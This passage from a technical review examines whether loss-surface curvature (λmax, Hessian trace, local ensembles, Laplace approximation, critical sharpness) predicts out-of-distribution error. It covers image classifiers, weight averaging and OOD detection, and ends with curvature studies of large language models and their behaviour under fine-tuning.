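The optimizer with the lower λmax also has the lower OOD error in 14 of the 15 pairs, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.87. If the two rankings were unrelated, a τ this high would occur less than 1% of the time. This is some of the most direct evidence that λmax can rank networks by OOD error, but it covers only six optimizers on one dataset, and the eigenvalues come from one of the four choices of test domain.

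The difference in λmax between two optimizers poorly predicts the difference in their accuracy. SAM's λmax is 75 times lower than Adam's, but its accuracy is only 1.1 points higher. FAD's λmax is 2.5 times lower than SAM's, and its accuracy is 2.9 points higher. SGD and Adam differ by 5% in λmax and by 4.3 points in accuracy. On OfficeHome, SGD and AdamW were slightly more accurate than SAM and GAM, so ranking the optimizers by λmax would fail there if the eigenvalues followed the same pattern as on PACS.

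FAD also takes about three times as long per update as Adam. Across four datasets, its accuracy was 2.4 points higher than Adam's after the same number of updates (5,000). When Adam ran for three times as many updates, which took slightly less time than FAD's run, the gap narrowed to 1.4 points.

The next table compares average accuracies on the five datasets that Cha and colleagues used.

| Training method | SWAD experiments | FAD experiments |
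|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Adam) | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| SAM | 64.5% | 64.1% |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| SWAD with SAM | 65.5% | |
| FAD | | 65.3% |
| SWAD with FAD | | 66.5% |

SAM's average gain in the SWAD experiments was small, and its results varied by dataset. Compared with the rerun of ordinary training, its accuracy was up to 2.1 points higher on four datasets but 4.5 points lower on TerraIncognita. In the FAD experiments, SAM raised accuracy on TerraIncognita by 1.3 points.

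More recent methods build on the same idea. *DGSAM* (2025) targets sharpness in each training domain separately. Combined with SWAD, it averaged 67.8% on the five datasets, 0.9 points above SWAD's original result. Another variant, SAGM, averaged 66.1% without SWAD.

### Is flatness the cause?

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that weight averaging helps for a reason other than flatness. They trained networks on three of OfficeHome's styles and tested them on the fourth, art. SAM and weight averaging gave similar Hessian traces, but averaging gave better OOD accuracy. Combining the two gave the flattest networks, but they were no more accurate than those from averaging alone. SWAD did worse when combined with SAM.

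Their explanation is that averaging weights approximates an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. If M networks have weights close to their average θ̄, each network's output is roughly the output at θ̄ plus a term proportional to θₘ − θ̄. These differences add up to zero, so the average of the outputs is close to the output of the averaged network. For squared error, the expected error of the averaged network is then about

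bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M.

The bias is the error of the average prediction over many training runs, the variance is how much predictions differ between runs, and the covariance is how much the networks being averaged tend to make the same errors.

For example, suppose ordinary training has a squared bias of 0.05, a variance of 0.10 and a covariance of 0.04. A single network has an expected error of 0.15, and an average of 20 has an expected error of 0.093. Suppose SAM lowers the variance to 0.08 but makes the networks more alike, raising the covariance to 0.07. A single SAM network then has a lower expected error, 0.13, but an average of 20 has a higher one, about 0.12. Ramé and colleagues found that networks from different points in a SAM run made less diverse predictions than networks from an ordinary run. Cha and colleagues had suggested a similar reason why combining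 SAM with SWAD worked poorly.

The ensemble explanation also implies that averaging should fail when the relation between input and label changes. Ramé and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, such a change increases bias, which averaging can't reduce, whereas moving the inputs away from the training data increases variance, which averaging can reduce. Averaging did fail on ColoredMNIST, where the link between color and label reverses at test time. This result doesn't decide between the two explanations, because Cha and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the labeling rule stays the same.

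Later results complicate the argument because adding FAD to SWAD raised average accuracy by 1.2 points, so flatness-seeking training and weight averaging can work well together. The ensemble explanation could be consistent with this gain if FAD preserves more diversity than SAM, which would be easy to measure. There is strong evidence that flatness doesn't fully explain SWAD, but it doesn't rule out that flatness contributes.

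Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested the role of flatness, defined as a low Hessian trace, in networks with one hidden layer, where they could identify the flattest solutions exactly. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two. In their experiments, the lists had 30 entries, and the networks trained on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs. They measured in-distribution error.

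| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM's solution generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Bias terms and simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

In a network with bias terms (adjustable constants added to each unit's input) and no layer normalization, SAM found a flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay but did worse on new inputs. With layer normalization, which rescales the hidden layer's outputs to a standard length, SAM's solution generalized almost perfectly. Equally flat solutions exist that fail on every unseen input, so flatness alone can't explain why SAM found one that generalizes.

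With bias terms and no normalization, a network that is useless on new inputs can be as flat as one that is always correct. One solution uses a separate hidden unit for each training example and outputs zero for every other input. Another uses four hidden units, one for each combination of the input's first two entries, and is correct on every input. Both have a trace of 4√31, or about 22.3, the lowest possible for a network that fits the training data.

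In the memorizing network, no two examples share a hidden unit, so the curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, each with an eigenvalue of about 0.22. In the four-unit network, about 25 examples share each unit and their gradients overlap, which raises λmax to about 3. The trace doesn't distinguish the two networks, and λmax ranks them in the wrong order.

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for convex problems, where the loss surface has no separate valleys. It proves that one sharpness-aware method converges to a flat minimum but can still perform worse on new data than ordinary gradient descent. It also proves that SAM may end at a minimum that isn't flat.

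Researchers have proposed several other explanations for SAM's gains. Schapiro and Zhao cite findings that SAM produces simpler, lower-rank features, limits the damage from mislabeled examples, and makes networks rely more evenly on different features. This more even reliance could matter most when a spurious correlation breaks, because a network that uses both the bird and the background can still use the bird when the background misleads.

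*Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) found that SAM also makes networks less confident, and that their probabilities stayed well calibrated on corrupted images. Lower confidence can reduce OOD loss without correcting any predictions. But it probably can't explain SAM's low λmax on PACS, because less confident networks tend to have higher curvature late in training.

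### What a gain from SAM implies about λmax

If SAM lowers both λmax and OOD error, the two will correlate in a collection that includes networks trained with and without it. Suppose there are ten of each, every SAM network has a lower λmax and a lower error than every ordinary one, and λmax is unrelated to error within each group. λmax and error then rank all 100 pairs between groups the same way, while the 90 pairs within groups cancel on average, so Kendall's τ is about 100/190, or 0.53. Even with this correlation, λmax would not help predict error for anyone who already knew which networks used SAM.

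A reduction in OOD error from SAM therefore supports the between-network claim only for comparisons across training methods. It does not show that λmax can be used to pick the best of several networks trained with the same method, and it is not evidence for the between-dataset or per-input claims. SAM could also fail to reduce OOD error even if λmax predicted that error well among networks trained without SAM, for example if the amount of noise in training affected both λmax and OOD error.

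A better test would be to train many networks at each of several values of ρ, changing only the random seed within each group. If λmax predicted OOD error among networks with the same ρ and similar ID error, it would add information missing from the training records.

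## Does curvature at the new inputs reveal extrapolation?

When a single network faces new inputs, the danger arguably lies in the flat directions of the loss, although comparisons between networks usually treat steep directions as the dangerous ones. The training data fix the weights along steep directions, because any change there raises the loss. Along a flat direction, many values fit the training data almost equally well, so the value that training reaches depends partly on noise and the random seed, and so does any prediction that relies on that direction.

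*Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) adds that loss gradients tend to lie along steep directions for typical training examples but can lie along flat ones for unusual examples. If so, the direction of an input's gradient could show whether the input resembles the training data.

### A regression example

Suppose a linear model with two weights learns from 100 examples whose labels contain noise of variance 1. Its two features are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.01. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian is close to diag(1, 0.01). The noise gives each fitted weight an error with a variance of about 1/(100λ), where λ is the curvature along that weight. That variance is about 0.01 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

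On new data that follow the same rule, with feature variances t₁ and t₂, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is about

(1/100)(t₁/1 + t₂/0.01).

The error is 0.02 on data like the training set. If both features have a variance of 1 in the new data, the error rises to 1.01, of which the flat direction contributes 1.00. Raising the second feature's variance to 1 in the training data cuts the error on the new data from 1.01 to 0.02. The top eigenvalue is 1 either way, so λmax does not reflect this fiftyfold difference in error. The trace changes in the wrong direction, rising from 1.01 to 2 as the error falls.

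Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version. Let I_S be the expected Hessian on the training distribution and I_T the expected Hessian on the new one, with labels drawn from the true model. For enough training examples n, the excess loss on the new data is at most a constant times

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

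apart from a logarithmic factor. In the regression example, the trace is 101 before the change to the training data and 2 after it. They also prove that no other training method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true rule and that the training loss has a single minimum. Deep networks violate the second assumption, and I_S has no inverse if the loss is perfectly flat in any direction. A practical score has to handle those directions in some other way.

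### Local ensembles

Madras and colleagues designed a score for single inputs that keeps only the flat directions. It works as follows:

1. Use Lanczos iteration to find the m eigenvectors of the training Hessian whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
2. For a new input, compute g, the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to its weights.
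3. Subtract the part of g that lies along those eigenvectors. The score is the length of the remainder, ‖g − UUᵀg‖.

To see what the score measures, let P = I − UUᵀ, which projects any vector onto the remaining, flatter directions. Move the weights by Pz, where z is random with mean zero and covariance εI. The training loss barely changes, while the prediction changes by about gᵀPz. The variance of that change is

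ε gᵀPPᵀg = ε‖Pg‖²,

so its standard deviation is √ε times the score. The score is therefore proportional to how much the prediction varies across nearby networks that fit the training data about equally well. Madras and colleagues call this group of networks a local ensemble.

In the regression example, g is the input, and the top eigenvector is (1, 0). With m = 1, the input (1, 0) scores 0 and the input (0, 1) scores 1. Label noise gives the predictions at these inputs variances of 0.01 and 1, respectively, so the input with the higher score has the less reliable prediction.

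If m, the number of eigenvectors, is too small, the score includes directions that the data determine, and if m is too large, the score omits some directions that the data don't determine. Madras and colleagues give no rule for choosing m in advance, but one long Lanczos run supplies the eigenvectors for every smaller m, so trying many values takes little extra computation.

### How well local ensembles work

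Madras and colleagues first compared the score with a real ensemble. For each of four small tabular datasets, they trained 20 networks that differed only in random seed, then correlated each test input's average score with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. The Pearson correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for Boston house prices and for abalone, and 0.50 for diabetes, where the data seemed much noisier. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.86 across 20 simulated quantum circuits trained to distinguish two species of iris.

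These correlations support the derivation, but they overstate how well the score would work for a single network, because averaging over 20 networks removes some of the noise. Ensemble spread is also an imperfect guide to error, since 20 networks that all make the same mistake have no spread.

In the sine-curve test, Madras and colleagues trained small networks on noisy values of sin 4x, with x between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2. They used the score to flag test points between −3 and 4 that fell outside those intervals. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the network they examined, two eigenvectors were enough for an AUROC above 0.9, and ten worked best. But each network had only about 20 weights, so ten eigenvectors covered nearly half of all directions.

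In another test, Madras and colleagues created flat directions on purpose by adding features to the tabular data that were weighted averages of two existing features. During training, a network could shift weight between a new feature and the two original ones without changing its predictions. For some test inputs, they drew the values of the new features independently, so each value looked normal but the combination was new. The score detected these inputs better than three methods based on distance to the nearest familiar example.

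The results were mixed on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as eyeglasses. Madras and colleagues trained classifiers to predict one attribute, using only photographs in which a second attribute matched it. For example, every man in one training set wore glasses and no woman did. The two attributes disagreed in half of the test photographs, and the table gives the AUROC for detecting that half. The confidence score is one minus the network's highest output probability.

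| Label and matched attribute | Error, attributes agree | Error, attributes disagree | Confidence | Best nearest-neighbor method | Local ensemble, loss gradient | Local ensemble, prediction gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 3% | 98% | 0.738 | 0.589 | 0.770 | 0.364 |
| Male, hat | 6% | 96% | 0.677 | 0.578 | 0.684 | 0.544 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 1% | 90% | 0.461 | 0.521 | 0.454 | 0.519 |
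| Attractive, hat | 2% | 93% | 0.433 | 0.547 | 0.456 | 0.582 |

Neither version of the score worked on all four tasks. The prediction version did much worse than chance on the first task, where the loss version did best. Choosing the right version for a task would require examples of the inputs the score is supposed to find.

The true label is unknown, so the loss version computes a score for each possible label and takes the smallest. With two classes, let f be the difference between the logits and p the probability of the predicted class. The smallest loss gradient has length (1 − p)‖∇f‖, so the loss version's score is the confidence score, 1 − p, multiplied by the length of the flat part of ∇f. This explains why the two scores succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

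A network can fit the training data equally well by learning either attribute, but this one relied on the glasses almost every time, which gave it an error rate of 98%. If networks trained from other seeds do the same, they will agree on the wrong answer, and a measure of disagreement will miss most of the errors.

The choice of m may also have contributed. The CelebA networks had 1.37 million weights, so even 3,000 eigenvectors covered only 0.2% of the directions. Using more eigenvectors improved the loss version's results on two tasks but not consistently on the others.

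### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation is an older method that gives flat directions more weight without ignoring steep ones. It treats the trained weights as the center of a bell-shaped distribution that is narrow along steep directions and wide along flat ones. The variance of a prediction is then approximately

Σᵢ (gᵀvᵢ)²/(λᵢ + α),

where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton matrix, summed over the training examples instead of averaged. The positive constant α limits how far any weight can plausibly vary.

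For the regression example, the summed matrix is diag(100, 1). With a very small α, the formula gives the correct variances, 0.01 for the input (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). The local-ensemble scores for the same inputs are 0 and 1, because the method treats the steep direction as perfectly determined.

The two methods are similar, which is easier to see if the formula is multiplied by α, so that each direction has a weight of α/(λᵢ + α). With α = 1, the weight is 0.01 for an eigenvalue of 100 and 0.99 for an eigenvalue of 0.01. Local ensembles use a sharp cutoff instead, so each weight is either 0 or 1. Madras and colleagues object that the Laplace approximation breaks down when many eigenvalues are near zero, because their reciprocals become very large. This objection applies to the version they analyze, which leaves out α. With α included, each direction's weight in the original formula is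 at most 1/α.

### Saving memory with sketches

For each direction they treat separately, both methods have to store an eigenvector with one entry per weight. In *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) reduce this storage by compressing each vector as Lanczos iteration produces it. They multiply the vector by a random matrix that shortens it to s entries while roughly preserving lengths and angles. After the last iteration, they make the short vectors perpendicular to each other. They prove that this gives nearly the same result as making the full vectors perpendicular and then compressing them.

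For a network with 25 million weights and ten outputs, 100 full eigenvectors contain 2.5 billion numbers. With s = 1 million, the compressed version needs about 126 million numbers to score new inputs, roughly a twentieth as many. The error is on the order of √(100 × 10/s), or 3%. In the underlying proof, however, this error is relative to the length of the gradient. If nearly all of an input's gradient lies along the top eigenvectors, the remainder is small and the error could be larger than the score.

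Miani and colleagues tested several methods with only enough memory for three full-length vectors. This limited ordinary local ensembles to three eigenvectors and deep ensembles (independently trained networks whose disagreement is the score) to three networks. The diagonal Laplace method stores one curvature value per weight and ignores how weights interact.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Sketched score | Local ensemble | Diagonal Laplace | Deep ensemble |
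|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| CelebA | Food | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The sketched score usually beat ordinary local ensembles because it could use more eigenvectors in the same memory. But its performance depended heavily on the datasets. A network trained on digits gave pictures of clothing lower scores than digits about three times in four, while a network trained on clothing separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. On CIFAR-100 and corrupted images, every method performed close to chance. In a single network trained on ImageNet with eight classes held out, the sketched score's AUROC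 ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes.

The sizes of the leading eigenvalues hardly mattered in these tests. A low-rank Laplace method, which weights the same few eigenvectors by their eigenvalues, matched the results of local ensembles to two decimal places on every dataset in the table.

It is unclear whether detection needs the training curvature. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) used a low-rank approximation of the Fisher information matrix and reported detection as good as or better than existing methods. But *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023) improved detection on CIFAR and ImageNet by replacing the curvature matrix with the identity, so knowing which directions were flat did not help in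 those tests. With the identity, the Laplace variance becomes ‖g‖²/(1 + α), which depends on the length of the gradient but not on its direction.

### Curvature measured on the new data

All these scores measure curvature on the training data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the trained weights fixed and recomputes the Hessian on each new dataset, which bears directly on the between-dataset claim. The paper uses ResNet-18s for the first three training sets in the table and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version. The table lists top eigenvalues averaged over the datasets in each group.

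| Training data | Familiar images | Near group | Far group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-200 | 549 | 942 | 1,627 |
| ImageNet-1K | 702 | 1,170 | 1,972 |

(The paper's summary table gives 1,148 for the far group on ImageNet-200, but that average leaves out one of the three datasets, the nature photographs in iNaturalist. The value above includes it.)

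The increase from familiar to unfamiliar images is large and appears on every dataset. The increase from near to far images is less consistent. For the CIFAR networks, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. In the CIFAR-100 network, λmax was 4,766 on house numbers and 2,843 on handwritten digits, but only 937 on textures and 845 on scenes. The value for scenes was barely above the 769 for Tiny ImageNet, a near dataset. The average trace in this network was nearly the same for the two groups, at 25,447 and 26,034.

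Another problem with the ImageNet groups is that the benchmark sorts its datasets by how hard they are to detect as out-of-distribution, so the far group contains the images that existing detectors already find easily. If those detectors and λmax both respond to low confidence, the far group's higher curvature is partly a result of how the datasets were grouped.

It is also unclear exactly which Hessian the table describes. Park and colleagues call it the Hessian of "the loss" and do not state the loss function or the labels for the unfamiliar images. Cross-entropy needs a label from the network's own classes, and a handwritten digit has no correct label in a network trained on animals and vehicles. They could have used the network's predicted class, an arbitrary label, or the label-free energy function that their detection method uses:

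energy = log Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where zₖ is the score of class k. Cross-entropy equals this energy minus the score of the labeled class, so all these choices give the same Gauss-Newton matrix. They can still give different full Hessians, especially with arbitrary labels, because the network's errors would then be large. Reporting λmax for the Gauss-Newton matrix would avoid the ambiguity.

### Why confident mistakes look flat

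For single inputs, as for whole networks, curvature depends strongly on confidence. In logistic regression, the score is s = w·x, and the probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the label is class 1, the loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to s is p − 1. If the label is class 0, the loss is −log(1 − p), and its derivative is p. The two derivatives differ only by a constant, so the second derivative is the same for both labels:

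dp/ds = p(1 − p).

Since s changes with the weights at rate x, the Hessian with respect to the weights is p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖x‖². For an input of length 1, this gives:

| Probability of the predicted class | Prediction | Loss | λmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Correct | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | Correct | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | Wrong | 4.61 | 0.0099 |

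A confident mistake therefore has the same curvature as a confident correct answer, and about 1/24 the curvature of a hesitant correct answer. Moving far from the training data can reduce the curvature. If an input of length 1 has a score of 2, its λmax is 0.105. An input five times as long in the same direction has a score of 10 and a λmax of about 0.001, because the fall in p(1 − p) outweighs the 25-fold increase in ‖x‖².

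Park and colleagues recognize that large internal features push the probabilities toward 0 and 1, which makes the curvature vanish. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the average score of unfamiliar inputs is no farther from the decision boundary than that of familiar inputs. Under this assumption, they prove that unfamiliar inputs have higher average curvature in a two-class model with bell-shaped feature distributions. This assumption excludes shifts that make the classifier more confident on average.

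Their detection method, FOLD, partly corrects for large features by dividing each feature vector by a power of its length. It then takes the trace of the Hessian with respect to the features, instead of the weights, because this is almost as fast as an ordinary prediction. If wₖ is the final layer's weight vector for class k, the trace equals

Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σₖ pₖwₖ.

For a given network, this curvature depends only on the class probabilities after the features are rescaled. It is highest when the probability is spread over classes with very different weight vectors, so it essentially measures confidence, taking into account how similar the classes are.

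FOLD reached an average AUROC of 0.872 across the four benchmarks, compared with 0.844 for the highest output probability alone. Park and colleagues chose the power in the rescaling using a separate set of unfamiliar images. When they used only familiar images to choose it, the average fell to 0.862, about the same as a nearest-neighbor method.

They plotted the trace of the Hessian with respect to the weights for single images but gave no AUROC. Most familiar images had low traces, while those of unfamiliar images were higher and more spread out. In the CIFAR-100 network, the unfamiliar images formed two groups, perhaps because the network was confident about the images in the lower group. This could be checked by comparing each image's trace with the highest probability the network gave any class.

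### Putting the two approaches together

In local ensembles, low curvature is a warning sign, while Park and colleagues find that unfamiliar data have high curvature. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the Hessian on the training data and the second concerns the Hessian on the new data. The expression Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n contains both. Error is high when the new data have high curvature in directions where the training data have low curvature.

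Neither matrix is enough by itself. In the regression example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a λmax of 1, but the variance of the prediction is 100 times larger for the second. Ranking new datasets by their own top eigenvalues can also give the wrong order. Data with feature variances of 4 and 0.01 have a λmax of 4 and an expected excess error of 0.05, while data with variances of 1 and 1 have a λmax of 1 and an expected excess error of 1.01.

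The Laplace approximation combines the two matrices. For a linear model with squared error, averaging its variance over the new inputs gives Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n when α is close to zero and the noise variance is 1. This average is therefore a better-motivated candidate for the between-dataset claim than λmax on the new data. It still covers only errors from imprecisely determined weights, so it would miss a change in the labeling rule or a shortcut that every trained network learns. Fisher alignment also compares the training data with the new data, but it uses only the leading eigenvectors, which leaves out most flat directions.

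### Detecting unseen classes and estimating error

Detecting out-of-distribution data is a different task from estimating a network's error on it. Park and colleagues define out-of-distribution data as images from classes absent from training, so the error rate is 100% in both their near and far groups. The increase in λmax from 1,228 to 3,417 in the CIFAR-10 networks therefore corresponds to no increase in error.

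When the classes stay the same, a perfect detector can be useless for estimating error. For example, a score that is higher for every blurred image than for every clean one has an AUROC of 1, even if it is unrelated to which blurred images the network classified correctly.

Kempkes and colleagues repeated the sine-curve test with quantum circuits. The circuits compute sums of sines and cosines, so their predictions were fairly accurate even outside the training intervals, but the local-ensemble score was still high there. When the data followed a straight line instead, the predictions outside the intervals were poor, and the score was again higher there than inside them. In both cases the score indicated where training data were missing, but it did not distinguish good predictions from bad ones. In another experiment, the average score rose as they rotated images of clothing further, which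 is consistent with the between-dataset claim, but they did not compare the score with the circuit's accuracy on those images.

Detectors can also miss ordinary mistakes on familiar data. In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) found that, for small networks and simple datasets, the top Hessian eigenvectors align closely with the loss gradients of inputs near the boundary between two classes. Local ensembles remove those directions from an input's gradient. If the cosine between the gradient and a top eigenvector is 0.99, removing that eigenvector leaves only 14% of the gradient's length. An ambiguous input near the boundary could therefore have a low score even though the network has close to an even chance of misclassifying it.

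The CelebA experiment comes closest to testing whether the local-ensemble score predicts error on individual inputs, because the networks misclassified at least 90% of the photographs in one half of the test set and at most 6% in the other. Even when the better version of the score was chosen for each task in hindsight, its AUROC ranged from 0.519 to 0.770.

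## What has been measured in large language models?

Very little of the research on curvature in large language models measures OOD error, meaning the errors a model makes on unfamiliar text while its weights stay fixed. Most studies instead examine poor performance after further training on new data, or abilities lost when someone alters the weights, for example by rounding them to save memory. In both cases the change in the weights is known, so curvature has a more direct role than when only the data change.

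### The cost of eigenvalues at scale

At 32-bit precision, one Lanczos vector for a model with 7 billion weights takes 28 gigabytes of memory, so 40 of them take more than a terabyte. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, ran 1,200 steps on a model with only 168 million weights. Their vectors filled about 750 gigabytes across 16 H100 processors, and each Hessian-vector product used 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). Estimating λmax alone takes far fewer steps, but standard fast attention code, such as Flash Attention, usually lacks the second derivatives that an exact Hessian-vector product requires.

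*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* used differences between gradients to estimate a Hessian spectrum for OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. The run had only ten Lanczos steps and no reorthogonalization. For a model of that size, the general bound on the average Lanczos error is above 100% after ten steps, so it gives no guarantee about the accuracy of the λmax estimate.

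For a model with 32 billion weights, one Hessian-vector product on 64 passages of 1,024 tokens took 9.4 seconds on eight processors. At that rate, a product over 10 million tokens would take about 24 minutes, and 40 Lanczos steps would take about 16 hours.

The top eigenvalue may also describe only a small part of a language model. Each possible next token is a class. Meterez and colleagues found that models trained with small or medium batches had roughly as many leading eigenvalues as tokens in their vocabulary (8,192). The corresponding eigenvectors lay mostly in the final layer, which turns internal features into token scores.

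### Critical sharpness

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, avoid Hessian-vector products altogether. They take the direction d of the next training update and find the smallest learning rate η_c at which the step θ − η_c d raises the loss. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c. The search works as follows:

1. Guess a learning rate η and compute the loss at θ − ηd.
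2. Double η until the loss exceeds its current value, or halve η until it doesn't. The last two values bracket η_c.
3. Bisect the interval until its ends differ by less than about 6%, and take the midpoint.

This usually takes five or six forward passes (evaluations of the loss without a gradient), though the first measurement may take more if the guess is poor.

On a quadratic surface, critical sharpness equals dᵀHd/dᵀg, where g is the gradient. For plain gradient descent, d = g, and the expression becomes

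Σcᵢ²λᵢ / Σcᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed λmax. For the toy Hessian diag(100, 1), a gradient of (1, 1) gives 50.5, while a gradient of (0.1, 1) gives only 1.98. Two networks with the same λmax can therefore have very different critical sharpness.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each weight's step by its recent gradients. Critical sharpness then reflects the eigenvalues of a rescaled Hessian, and the rescaling depends on the training history as well as the current weights. This makes critical sharpness less suitable for comparing models from different developers, though it matters less for following one training run.

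Kalra and colleagues checked critical sharpness on small image classifiers and GPT-style transformers, then measured it on public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Critical sharpness fell early in training and then rose as the learning rate declined. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Lanczos iteration on models with 93 and 170 million weights and found a similar early fall in the top eigenvalues themselves. However, in Kalra and colleagues' image classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step, λmax rose steadily at first, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. Critical sharpness is therefore a useful substitute for λmax in monitoring training, but it doesn't estimate the value of λmax.

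### Curvature on one dataset while training on another

Kalra and colleagues also define relative critical sharpness, which uses two datasets. They compute the update d from the new training data, then search for the learning rate at which d raises the loss on other data, such as the original web text. They measured relative critical sharpness for OLMo-2 with mixtures of web text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the value for web text was about ten times the values for other tasks. The curves for different tasks crossed at about 70% web text, which suggested that this mixture would allow the largest learning rate without harming any task.

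They then trained the model on a billion tokens with various mixtures and learning rates. Scores on grade-school mathematics problems were usually highest with little web text and a high learning rate, but that combination lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%, though this depends on how much one values each test.

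Relative critical sharpness also mixes curvature with conflict between gradients. On a quadratic surface, it is about dᵀH₁d/dᵀg₁, where g₁ and H₁ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the web text. If d has length 1 and the curvature along it is 1, the value is 1 when dᵀg₁ is 1 but 100 when dᵀg₁ is 0.01, even though the curvature is the same. It can therefore exceed the λmax of the web-text loss, unlike critical sharpness under gradient descent. The experiment tested performance after further training and did not compare the measure with the original model's errors on unfamiliar text.

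### Basins in the weights

In *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and moved their weights in random directions. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety barely changed up to a certain distance, then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the stable region a basin. Basins were wider in larger models, and in two of the three models the coding basin was narrower than the safety basin. When they moved the weights in the most damaging direction they could find, every score was already at its worst at the smallest distance they plotted.

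This difference is expected, because the increase in loss from random steps depends on the trace rather than λmax. In a model with 7 billion weights and a trace 100 times λmax, a random step typically has to be more than 8,000 times as long as a step along the top eigenvector to raise the loss by the same amount. The worst-direction curves also coincide for all the models, so they cannot be used to rank them.

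The basins appeared only when each answer was scored as right or wrong, and the surface was smooth under a likelihood-based score. A model may become less confident as its weights move yet still give the same final answers, so a wide basin does not imply that the Hessian's eigenvalues are small.

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that is not random, but not necessarily the worst one either. Chen and colleagues found that training on data similar to the original data followed a direction about as safe as a random one, while training on instructions that differed more from that data gave a narrower basin. They also found that ten steps on harmful examples destroyed the model's safety but left its mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact, so that direction was not close to the worst one for those abilities.

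Their theorem bounds the damage from any fine-tuning, including malicious fine-tuning. It applies to a model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight. If the noisy model's average score is a, and fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, then

average score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For safety in Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established a score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score falls to 0.5 when d is only 0.0038. The random noise itself has a length of about 250, and a single full-size Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move the weights by about 0.8. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. It is loose because it has to cover the worst direction.

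Training for average-case flatness gave better results than the bound suggests. Chen and colleagues pretrained a 127-million-weight version of GPT-2 while adding random noise to its weights. After fine-tuning, it lost less of its earlier performance than versions pretrained with ordinary Adam or SAM. This is some evidence, from one small model, that average-case flatness matters more than worst-case flatness for further training.

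### Curvature and forgetting

Fine-tuning that moves the weights by Δ raises the loss on the original data by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of that loss. This is similar to the argument about shifted loss surfaces, except that here Δ is known.

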